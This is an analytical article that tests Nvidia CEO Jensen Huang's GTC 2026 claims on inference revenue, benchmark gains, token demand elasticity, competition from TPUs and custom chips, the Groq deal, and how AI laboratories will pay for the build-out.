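| Tier | Price per million tokens | Largest gain in throughput that Huang claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No figure |
| Medium | $3 | 35-fold, Blackwell over Hopper |
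| High | $6 | 3-fold, Vera Rubin over Blackwell |
| Premium | $45 | 10-fold, Vera Rubin over Blackwell |
| Possible future tier | $150 | Needs the Groq system |

Huang's gigawatt example gives each tier a quarter of the power. A tier's revenue is its power multiplied by its tokens per watt and its token price. Total revenue across the four tiers rose fivefold with each new generation. *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), a critical blog post by a conference attendee, puts the revenue on his chart at $30 billion a year for Blackwell and $150 billion for Vera Rubin. Hopper's revenue would then be about $6 billion a year.

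The fivefold rise in revenue from Blackwell to Vera Rubin is consistent with the gains in the table. If all the revenue comes from the high and premium tiers, Blackwell earned about 71 per cent from the high tier and 29 per cent from the premium one. The step from Hopper to Blackwell is harder to explain. Huang said that the 35-fold gain came in the tier where providers earn most of their money, but if that tier had supplied more than a seventh of Hopper's revenue, the total would have risen more than fivefold.

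### Whether every token finds a buyer

The example assumes that buyers take everything each tier can produce and that prices stay the same. With revenue divided as above, Vera Rubin's premium tier would bring in about $86 billion a year. To earn that at $45 per million tokens, a single data centre would have to sell 1.9 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 160 trillion a month. That is more than a third of the roughly 430 trillion tokens a month that Google's entire API was handling at the time of the keynote, most of them probably far cheaper than $45 per million.

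Huang also said that Nvidia's suppliers could build systems for "multi gigawatts" of AI factories a month. Two gigawatts a month would be 24 gigawatts a year. If each gigawatt needed $150 billion in annual revenue, those data centres would need $3.6 trillion a year. By comparison, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

The equal split is also a problem because an owner who could sell unlimited tokens at fixed prices would give all the power to whichever tier earned most per watt. Dividing the power makes sense if each tier has a limited number of buyers, but the revenue calculation doesn't account for that limit.

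One owner might still come close to Huang's result by upgrading before everyone else, since a single data centre has little effect on the market price. When all owners upgrade, they have to cut prices to sell the extra tokens. If a 1 per cent price cut raises use by 1.1 per cent, selling five times as many tokens brings in only about 16 per cent more revenue. An owner who keeps the old chips then has to sell at the lower price without any reduction in costs. This pressure is a better argument for buying Vera Rubin than Huang's promise of five times the revenue, but only while somebody can still make a profit.

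Competition was already strong among companies that run open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 companies selling access to models on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. In an October 2025 post on an earlier round of benchmarks, Nvidia calculated that $5 million of Blackwell hardware could earn $75 million from DeepSeek's R1 model. An opportunity for a 15-fold return attracts new sellers until it disappears. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated that providers of two Llama 3 models charged less than twice what they would pay to rent the GPUs.

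Prices change much less often for closed models than for open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations and open models in 10.5 per cent. Anthropic priced Claude 4 Sonnet the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Huang's assumption of unchanged prices is therefore more realistic for a company with its own leading model than for one that runs another company's model.

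*GTC 2026 recap* also objects that revenue per gigawatt leaves out the cost of the building and chips, the chips' loss of value as they age, and their idle time. The post puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt Blackwell site at about $10 billion, which looks far too low, since Huang put the site at $40 billion before any computers go in. Its claim that the value of a GPU's work falls by 70 to 80 per cent in two years also fits poorly with the rising price of H100 rental contracts in early 2026. Its objection about idle time is sound, because a data centre that is busy half the time earns half the revenue. The post still concludes that Vera Rubin is better value than Blackwell.

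### The benchmark behind the 35-fold and 50-fold claims

Huang said that a year earlier he had promised a 35-fold gain in performance per watt from Blackwell, and that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had accused him of "sandbagging" because the true figure was 50. The evidence is a benchmark that Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) published in *InferenceX v2* a month before the keynote.

The main comparison used DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with about 670 billion parameters. The Hopper system was a strong baseline that ran prefill and decode on separate groups of H100s, spread the experts across many GPUs and used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and then checks them in a single pass. The Blackwell systems were 72-GPU racks, either the original GB200 or the GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra chips.

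| Measure | Tokens per second per user | Gain over H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dollar | 40 | 9.7-fold |
| Throughput, GB200 | 75 | Up to 55-fold |
| Throughput, GB200 | 116 | Up to 98-fold |
| Throughput, GB300 | 116 | Up to 100-fold |
| Tokens per dollar | 116 | Up to 65-fold |

The gain grows with speed largely because the H100s' throughput falls towards zero as the required speed rises, so any system that can still deliver that speed looks far better by comparison. A smaller part of the gain comes from number formats, since the 100-fold result compares four-bit numbers on Blackwell with eight-bit numbers on Hopper. With eight-bit numbers on both, the gain was up to 65-fold.

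Nvidia's own post on the results, Eassa's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, claims up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token for GB300. The 35 in Huang's earlier promise referred to performance per watt. Eassa says the savings are largest for services that need fast responses.

Most users got slower service than that. Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of DeepSeek R1 on OpenRouter delivered about 35 tokens per second to each user. The coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' study were not much faster. The benchmark result closest to those speeds is the 9.7-fold gain in tokens per dollar, so a buyer who wanted to provide the usual service for less money should have expected about a 10-fold gain, not 35-fold or 50-fold.

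The benchmark also differs from agent work because it feeds the models random data and turns off the reuse of cached prompts, while coding agents take nearly all their input from the cache. Patel and colleagues say that this makes real costs lower than the measured ones, but the ratio between two chips could rise or fall. Nvidia supplied systems for the tests and its engineers helped check the configurations, although SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark code.

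More recent results show how much the answer depends on speed and model. Using July 2026 prices, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens from a trillion-parameter Chinese model on GB200 at $0.06 at 64 tokens per second per user and $0.70 at 141. Slightly more than doubling the speed raised the cost almost 12-fold. The newer GB300 cost more per token than the GB200 at every speed listed, because its higher hourly cost outweighed any extra output.

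That steep rise in cost explains much of the gap between Huang's tiers. Patel and colleagues cite the fast mode that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.6, which runs about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. They explain that it needs smaller batches but no new hardware. A customer who pays the higher price is largely paying for the extra chip time.

Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 10 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt, based on Kimi K2 with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Nvidia later reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had also measured a tenfold gain, in its first benchmark on DeepSeek R1.

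### The 350-fold figure

Huang's boldest claim about efficiency was that a one-gigawatt factory's token rate will rise 350-fold. According to the notes in *GTC 2026 Keynote*, the slide compared a gigawatt of Vera Rubin with a gigawatt of Hopper and gave that increase in tokens per second, with half as many GPUs. The transcript garbles the figures as "from 2 million to 700,000,350 times increase," but Huang must have said "from 2 million to 700 million, a 350 times increase."

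Multiplying the 35-fold gain for Blackwell by the 10-fold gain for Vera Rubin also gives 350, but Huang claimed those gains for different tiers. The 350-fold figure also conflicts with his revenue example. If a Hopper data centre produced 2 million tokens per second all year and sold them all at $45 per million, it would earn about $2.8 billion, less than half the $6 billion that the example implies. The 350-fold figure probably compares the generations at one speed that Hopper could barely reach. It is not a good estimate of the gain across a normal mix of work.

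### When cheaper tokens raise spending on chips

Economists measure the response to a price change by its elasticity. With an elasticity of e, a 1 per cent fall in price raises use by about e per cent. Suppose the cost of a token falls by a factor of k and sellers pass on the whole saving. Use then grows by a factor of kᵉ, while each token needs only 1/k as much spending on chips. Total spending on chips therefore changes by a factor of

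kᵉ × 1/k = kᵉ⁻¹.

Spending rises if e is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table shows the effect on spending of a tenfold cost reduction, which is close to the benchmark's result at ordinary speeds, and of a 35-fold reduction, which is Nvidia's figure.

| Elasticity (e) | Spending after a 10-fold fall in cost | Spending after a 35-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 times | 0.20 times |
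| 0.8 | 0.63 times | 0.49 times |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.11 | 1.29 times | 1.48 times |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times | 2.04 times |

The rows with e above 1 are cases of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises the total amount used. William Stanley Jevons, for whom it is named, argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. The exact elasticity matters more as the efficiency gain grows. With a 35-fold gain, spending halves if the elasticity is 0.8 and doubles if it is 1.2.

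Software savings help Nvidia less than hardware savings of the same size, because they also apply to chips it has already sold. Huang said that a software update had raised the speed of an existing system from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000, a sevenfold gain. If the cost per token fell by the same factor, customers whose demand had an elasticity of 0.8 would need only 68 of every 100 chips they already owned. With an elasticity of 1.2, they would need 148, so Nvidia could sell them 48 more.

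### Token prices and the response of use

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Chips can explain only part of that drop, since smaller models, better software and competition between sellers also cut prices. Yet the average price OpenRouter customers paid hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models. Input tokens stayed near $1 per million and output tokens mostly cost $2 to $4 per million, before any caching discounts.

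OpenRouter's traffic grew about tenfold over roughly the same period, so spending on tokens must have grown nearly as fast. That is encouraging for Nvidia, but the growth came from better models, which made customers want more tokens at the same price, and the average token did not get cheaper. Another interpretation, closer to Huang's view, is that the price of a given level of capability fell sharply and customers bought far more capability.

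Direct estimates of elasticity are close to 1. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sold the same open model at different prices, using 32,539 daily observations. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for differences between models raised it to 1.08, and their preferred method, which also allows for differences between sellers, gave 1.11. With a standard error of 0.22, the true value could be somewhat below 1.

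Even 1.11 is probably too high for the whole market. When one seller cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other sellers, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response may come from the software rather than customers. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that their results count against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, because companies may take years to decide how to use AI, which daily price changes cannot capture.

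Two other analyses of OpenRouter data are consistent with this. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* estimates the elasticity at almost exactly 1 and finds that price explains only 18 per cent of the variation in a model's use. Aubakirova and colleagues describe overall demand as inelastic, although they found that some cheap, fast models attracted so many new tasks that total token use rose. However, OpenRouter's customers may compare prices more carefully than a large company with a long contract does.

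Evidence from 2026 shows that token use rose as prices fell, but it doesn't establish why. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March and 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell. Some of the paper's methods for isolating the effect of price suggested that lower prices slightly raised tokens per request, but another suggested the opposite. Developers also give harder work to better models, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of price from that of model quality.

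The Jevons effect is limited partly because tokens are often a small share of what a task costs. If a company spends $20 on tokens and $80 on an employee who checks the result, even free tokens would cut the total by only a fifth. A chip shortage can also keep token prices from falling, which leaves customers with no lower price to respond to. Early in 2026, when H100 rental prices were rising, part of the benefit of better hardware probably went to the companies that owned or made the chips. Nvidia can take some of that benefit by charging more for each new generation, which supports its revenue but leaves less of the savings to pass on to customers.

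Huang's forecast can come true without a Jevons effect if demand grows for other reasons, such as better models and new uses. It requires Nvidia's annual sales to slightly more than double from their fiscal 2026 level. If the cost of a token fell 10-fold and the elasticity of demand were 0.8, spending on chips would double if customers wanted 3.2 times as many tokens at unchanged prices. If the cost fell 35-fold, they would have to want about four times as many.

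## Nvidia and its rivals in inference

Even if demand for inference grows as Huang expects, Nvidia has to win the orders. Google, Amazon and several other companies make chips that run language models, and some of Nvidia's largest customers design their own. Huang argued in the keynote that these customers would keep buying Nvidia's systems anyway.

### Why steady workloads suit custom chips

Researchers constantly change the models they work on, so they want a chip whose software will run whatever they write. Nvidia has spent 20 years developing CUDA into that software. A company that serves one popular model performs nearly the same operations billions of times, so it can be worthwhile for its engineers to spend months adapting them to another chip.

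That engineering is largely a fixed cost, so it pays only for big buyers. Suppose it costs $200 million a year and the custom chip does the same work for 20 per cent less. A company that spends $10 billion a year on chips would save $2 billion, but one that spends $100 million would save only $20 million and should stay with Nvidia. Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* describes custom chips being used for predictable, high-volume work, with GPUs still used for tasks that need flexibility.

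The evidence supports the point about size better than the point about inference. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to more than a million of Google's TPUs by November 2025, mainly for training. If so, a large laboratory can leave CUDA even for training, which supposedly ties it to Nvidia.

Smaller buyers still face a software gap. Ibarra and colleagues report that work on the two main open programs for serving models concentrates on Nvidia when a new model comes out. Tuning the first model for Google's new TPU software, which was still in private testing in early September 2026, took hundreds of engineering hours.

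### The size of the competition

When Huang spoke, Anthropic's purchases were the best evidence that Nvidia had a serious rival. Anthropic had said in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and was expanding its use of TPUs. *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) reports that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPU racks from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, and then another $11 billion.

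AMD, which like Nvidia sells GPUs to any buyer, was much smaller. VoxBooster cites an estimate of $7 billion to $8 billion for its 2025 sales of AI GPUs, about 4 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. In January 2026 it agreed to take up to 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer for very fast inference.

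The deals have grown since. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, totals the TPU commitments in Anthropic's share-offering documents at roughly $400 billion, about half of the company's computing commitments. This total includes all of a $114.5 billion Google Cloud contract, although the filing does not give the TPU share. Details of the April agreements come from inter.capital, an investment site. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the TPU agreement at five gigawatts instead of 3.5.

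| Anthropic's commitment | Size | Made public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts | April 2026 | inter.capital |
| TPUs from Google and Broadcom, 2027 to 2031 | About 3.5 gigawatts | April 2026 | inter.capital |
| Five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | October 2026 | Parekh |
| Google Cloud, including TPUs | $114.5 billion | October 2026 | Parekh |
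| Possible further TPU spending, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | October 2026 | Parekh |

The amounts in these rows overlap, and most of the money comes after the period Huang's forecast covers. The Broadcom leases average about $32 billion a year, while the forecast left Nvidia with roughly $400 billion a year in sales to make in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Broadcom is also helping to finance these leases with a loan to Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic warns in its filing of potential conflicts of interest from the loan.

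Google is finding other customers for its TPUs. Parekh reports that OpenAI plans to buy them and that Oracle will rent them out from 2027, becoming the first major cloud provider other than Google to do so. But OpenAI has also committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, according to Huang.

Market share estimates differ in what they measure. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* gives Nvidia about 70 per cent of the AI chip market, while VoxBooster cites an estimate of about 80 per cent. Storm cites a SemiAnalysis projection that AMD's share would double to about 10 per cent by mid-2026.

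Tom's Hardware also reports a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026, with custom-chip shipments growing by 44.6 per cent and GPU shipments by 16.1 per cent. Those rates imply a custom share of about 24 per cent in 2025 and, if they continued for another year, about 32 per cent in 2027.

Losing four or five points of market share a year would not by itself prevent Nvidia from meeting Huang's forecast. If its share of spending fell from 70 to 65 per cent, its sales would still double if the market grew by 115 per cent. In its latest quarter, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue 110 per cent higher than a year earlier, so it can lose share and still grow very quickly.

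TPU output is also rising fast. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) says that Google's planned production would be in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. Comparisons in H100-equivalents use each chip's peak arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI warns that they are most accurate for training. They are less accurate for decode, where memory bandwidth sets the limit.

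A rival can also cost Nvidia money without winning any orders. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. Such a saving reduces Nvidia's revenue if it comes as a lower price, but leaves reported sales unchanged if Nvidia provides it by investing in the customer.

### When a free chip costs too much

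Huang argued that a chip with the wrong architecture is not cheap enough "even if it's free", because its owner still has to pay about $40 billion for a one-gigawatt site.

The site costs about $2.7 billion a year over the 15 years that Huang allowed. Suppose Nvidia's systems for it cost another $40 billion and last five years, which adds $8 billion a year. Leaving out electricity and interest, the site costs $10.7 billion a year with Nvidia's systems and $2.7 billion with free chips. Tokens from the free chips are more expensive only if those chips produce less than about a quarter (2.7/10.7) as many as Nvidia's systems.

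His argument is stronger when power is scarce and the owner can sell every token. Suppose the Nvidia site has revenue of $30 billion a year, the figure his revenue chart gave for Blackwell. Its profit is then $19.3 billion. To match that profit, the site with free chips would need $22 billion in revenue, which takes about 73 per cent of Nvidia's output. A free chip with half of Nvidia's output would make cheaper tokens but leave the owner with less profit.

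The claim's arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to chips that are far enough behind Nvidia's. When Huang called Nvidia's token cost "basically untouchable", nobody outside Google had published a test that could settle whether TPUs were that far behind. Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent test in September 2026. They ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, and on two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the newer B300, using eight-bit numbers on all three.

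| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a 20-second median response | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in the row above | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

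Ironwood was slower than Blackwell across most of the range, but its cost per token was lower because it costs less per hour to use. In February, Parameter put the price of a TPU at $10,500 to $15,000, against $40,000 to $50,000 for a Blackwell processor. A free Ironwood would easily beat Blackwell on cost per token, since Ironwood did so at full price in these tests.

Nvidia did better in the setups that its customers are likely to use for large models. It kept its lead with four-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process natively, although they reduce answer quality somewhat. The 72-GPU B300 rack, with prefill and decode on separate processors, delivered about 30 per cent more per dollar than Ironwood at middling response times. Google's public software could not yet split the work this way. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close the gap, but they had not tested that. The comparison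 did not include Rubin or Google's newest TPUs.

### Chips that run every model

Huang also argued that a flexible chip stays useful longer, because an owner who loses one kind of work can find another for it. Nvidia keeps improving the software for old chips because so many customers still use them. The rise in one-year H100 rental prices before the keynote supports his argument, though a shortage tends to hold up the price of any usable chip.

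This flexibility is worth most to a cloud company that doesn't know who its next customer will be. Google needs it less, because its own search engine, video site and Gemini models keep its TPUs busy. Outside customers for TPUs weaken the argument further, because another user can then take over a TPU too. Large buyers can also get flexibility by owning several kinds of chip. Anthropic says its mix lets it run each workload on the chips that suit it best.

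Huang's case for long chip life also conflicts with his case against free chips. An old Hopper system that its owner has already paid for is, in effect, a free chip. If Blackwell produces even ten times as many tokens per watt, a Hopper system falls far below the one-quarter threshold, and an owner short of power should replace it. Constellation Research made a similar point after the conference, saying that anyone who had built an AI data centre a year earlier would already have "buyer's remorse". Both arguments can hold during a shortage, when owners cannot get enough new chips to replace the old ones, but they will be harder to reconcile once supply catches up.

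As further evidence of breadth, Huang said that Meta's AI laboratory and Anthropic had chosen Nvidia in the past year, and that together they represented a third of the world's AI compute. The words "open source models" come directly after this in Nvidia's transcript, so it is unclear whether his figure included those.

Anthropic and Meta alone cannot account for a third. An article on longform.social gives Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity in H100-equivalents: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Google has more than any of them. Epoch AI also estimates that these five companies together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These estimates imply a world total of at least about 18 million, so Meta's share is at most an eighth.

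Anthropic's share has to be estimated from its spending. It spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, compared with a reported $16 billion at OpenAI, which used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing. If both companies paid the same per unit of computing, Anthropic used 4 to 6 per cent. Anthropic and Meta together would then account for no more than about 19 per cent, so open models would have to supply at least another 14 per cent. That is possible, but nobody has measured the share that open models supply.

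Even if the total is right, much of it was not new business for Nvidia. Meta already relied heavily on Nvidia's GPUs, while Anthropic did much of its computing on TPUs and Trainium. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that Anthropic's move towards Nvidia was accompanied by two commitments in November 2025: Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud.

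### Buyers outside the five largest clouds

Huang says about 40 per cent of Nvidia's business comes from buyers other than the top five hyperscalers, including regional and government-backed clouds, manufacturers, and companies that run their own servers. Few of them could afford to design their own chip, and many depend on Nvidia's CUDA software.

This protects a large part of the forecast. If the split held for the roughly $800 billion still to come when Huang spoke, $320 billion would come from these buyers and $480 billion from the top five. If the top five then moved a fifth of their planned purchases to custom chips, Nvidia would lose $96 billion, or 12 per cent of the $800 billion.

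Huang expects the 40 per cent to grow, eventually passing 60 per cent as factories and robots adopt AI, according to Quartr's summary of his session with analysts. Constellation Research quotes him as expecting that growth in a few years, which is too late to add much to sales through 2027. So far, though, ownership of computing has become more concentrated. The five largest hyperscalers' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent, according to Epoch AI, partly because the figure includes Google's and Amazon's own chips.

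The 40 per cent is also less diverse than it looks, because some of the buyers rent their chips to the same few laboratories. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which is outside the top five, $1.25 billion a month to use its Nvidia-based clusters, according to inter.capital, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Forkast reports a $10 billion, six-year agreement between Anthropic and Volta Infra for Vera Rubin capacity in Norway. If Anthropic moved that work to TPUs, Nvidia could lose orders from companies that have no chips of their own.

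Some of Nvidia's sales to the hyperscalers are safer than they look. Huang told analysts that Nvidia brings customers to the clouds, since developers who use CUDA want to rent GPUs. A cloud company that runs its own models on its own chips may still have to buy Nvidia's GPUs to rent to customers.

### The Groq deal and split decoding

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that made chips only for inference, and hired the team behind them. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, while Parameter and other outlets give $20 billion. Critics expected specialised chips like Groq's to take inference business from Nvidia.

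Groq's chips are fast at decode because they keep the model in SRAM, a type of memory that sits on the chip next to the arithmetic units. A GPU has to fetch the parameters from stacks of memory beside the processor. Groq's first chip could read SRAM at up to 80 terabytes per second, while the memory of a Blackwell processor is rated at about 8. At these rates, reading the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B takes 17.5 milliseconds on a single Blackwell processor and less than 2 milliseconds on Groq's chips, even if the chips that hold the model work one after another.

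But SRAM takes up a lot of space. Huang said one of the new Groq chips holds 500 megabytes and one Rubin chip 288 gigabytes. A model with a trillion eight-bit parameters therefore needs 2,000 Groq chips or four Rubin chips. The key-value cache needs memory too, and for one Llama 3 70B user with a context of about 128,000 tokens, it would fill another 86 Groq chips. Huang said this shortage of memory had kept Groq out of the mainstream.

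Nvidia's answer was to divide the work inside decode. Reuters described a simpler arrangement, with prefill on Rubin and decode on Groq, but Huang said that Rubin also does part of the decoding:

1. Rubin processes the prompt and builds the key-value cache, which stays in its large memory.
2. For each new token, Rubin does the attention step in a layer, because that step needs the cache.
3. Groq chips do the layer's feed-forward step, which needs the parameters but no cache.
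4. The result returns to Rubin for the next layer, and the cycle repeats until the last layer.

The two kinds of chip have to exchange data very quickly. At 1,000 tokens per second, each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers has 12.5 microseconds for both steps and the transfers between them, unless the system drafts several tokens at once. Nvidia connects the chips by Ethernet, with a special mode that Huang said cuts the delay by about half.

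Huang claimed a 35-fold gain in performance at the most valuable tier, and the keynote's video gave the same figure for throughput per megawatt. He did not clearly name the system used for comparison. Like Blackwell's largest gains, this one applies at extreme speeds and is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests. Huang was much more modest in his advice to customers, saying that those with mostly high-throughput work should buy only Vera Rubin, and those with a lot of coding and other high-value work should add Groq to perhaps a quarter of the data centre.

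The deal supports the critics on one important point, because Nvidia is unlikely to have paid $17 billion if its GPUs could already serve the fastest tier well. Huang had told buyers they should want a chip that runs everything, but half an hour later he recommended one "designed just for inference. This one workload." The research firm Forrester took the Groq chips as a sign that Nvidia expects inference to dominate AI work in the long run. Forrester also expects competition from custom chips to intensify.

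The Groq deal also shows how Nvidia can respond to rivals. Nvidia could afford to buy a design it lacked, and it already had the large-memory GPUs that Groq's chips needed to be practical for big models. Customers who want very fast tokens can now get them from Nvidia instead of Cerebras. The deal helps Nvidia much less against TPUs, which compete across the broad middle of the market, where Huang recommends Rubin alone.

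Groq's success could even reduce the sales that count towards Huang's $1 trillion forecast, which excludes Groq. Quartr reports that Nvidia expects Groq to handle 25 per cent of inference work and to raise customers' spending on computing by 25 per cent. The spending figure assumes that customers add Groq racks to the Rubin systems they would have bought anyway. But if a data centre has a fixed supply of power and its owner gives a quarter of it to Groq, it can run a quarter fewer Rubin racks. Nvidia might earn more from that site, but its Rubin sales there would fall.

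## Money, power and parts for the build-out

Customers may want far more computing than they can pay for or power. Huang's sixth premise is that they have the money, and that they and Nvidia can get enough electricity and parts. He said new capacity pays for itself because AI companies with more of it earn more.

### Capacity and revenue

Huang told the keynote audience that OpenAI was "completely compute constrained", according to Nvidia's transcript. A company in that position should earn more as soon as it gets more chips.

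Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of the claim that "compute equals revenues", because the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue growth over the previous quarter at about 45 per cent, or a little over $5 billion, to about $17 billion. The extra revenue roughly matched the cost of the extra capacity. Other costs rose too, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a second-quarter profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Some of the growth would probably have come without the extra computing, and Anthropic uses much of its computing for research, so the quarter supports the claim only loosely and does not support the idea that more computing always means more profit.

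*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that capacity costs about $40 billion a year per gigawatt on contracts of three to six months, and between 25% and just under 50% of that on contracts of five years or more. If Anthropic paid the short-term price, the same capacity would have cost less than $2.5 billion at long-term rates, and the quarter would have been profitable.

OpenAI's recent results fit Huang's claim less well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, had not changed in two months. Its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Either OpenAI added little capacity for customers in that time, or something other than capacity held back its growth. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's growth slowed in the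 third quarter partly because its models had lost ground to OpenAI's, a problem that more chips would not have fixed immediately.

### Revenue in March and since

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by the end of May, according to Particle News. Steady growth between those dates would put it at about $20 billion when Huang spoke. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter, after a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion, or $27 billion a year, and the annualised figure in March was probably about $25 billion.

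EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's latest run-rate revenue, which the company calculates from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions.

| Annualised revenue | March 2026 (estimated) | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $20 billion | $81 billion (end of October) |
| OpenAI | $25 billion | $50 billion (end of November) |
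| Together | $45 billion | $131 billion |

The day after the keynote, Huang told analysts that he wished both companies were public, because then investors would see what he saw. Constellation Research quotes him as saying that no start-up had ever been able to "increase revenues by $1 billion or $2 billion a week". Taken literally, this is impossible, because a company whose weekly sales grew by $1 billion every week would reach an annual rate of more than $500 billion after ten weeks.

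If Huang meant annualised revenue, he was right about Anthropic and, for part of the year, about OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $33 billion between February and the end of May, or about $2 billion a week, and by about $1.4 billion a week over the next four months. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports an increase of $10 billion in October, or more than $2 billion a week. OpenAI added a little over $1 billion a week from the second quarter to the end of September, then nothing for two months.

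### Revenue against spending

In February, the largest cloud companies were already on track for nearly $700 billion in capital spending in 2026. The two laboratories' latest annualised revenue is less than a fifth of that.

The comparison is a little harsh, because equipment bought in 2026 will earn money for several years. Spread over six years, $700 billion comes to about $117 billion a year. But data-centre owners receive only what the laboratories spend on computing. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year, some of it on research that investors may be funding. Each further year of capital spending adds to the annual cost. The cloud companies therefore have to recover most of the money from other customers and from their own businesses, such as search and advertising.

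Huang responded to talk of a bubble in November 2025 by describing three shifts in computing: from CPUs to GPUs, from older machine learning to generative AI, and from generative AI to agents (Fortune, 2026). He said cost savings and revenue growth fully funded the first two, while agents were a new layer that would need investment. On that account, the spending most at risk of disappointing is on agents, the part of his argument he stressed most in March.

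The laboratories have also promised to buy computing for many years ahead. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic can afford the first year. Mowshowitz reports that it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it on hand, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Costs over the following three and a quarter years average about $117 billion a year, well above its present annualised revenue. If Anthropic failed to keep growing, it would therefore suffer most after the end of 2027, when Huang's forecast ends.

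OpenAI's finances are tighter. Huang says it will spend $600 billion on Nvidia servers. Spread over five years, that would average $120 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's current revenue. To pay for it, OpenAI would need very fast growth or a great deal of investors' money.

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Some of Anthropic's agreements are take-or-pay, so it has to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it doesn't use it. Its SpaceX contract, with the 90-day exit, is at the other extreme. That contract is worth up to $45 billion through May 2029, according to inter.capital.

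### Nvidia's investments in its customers

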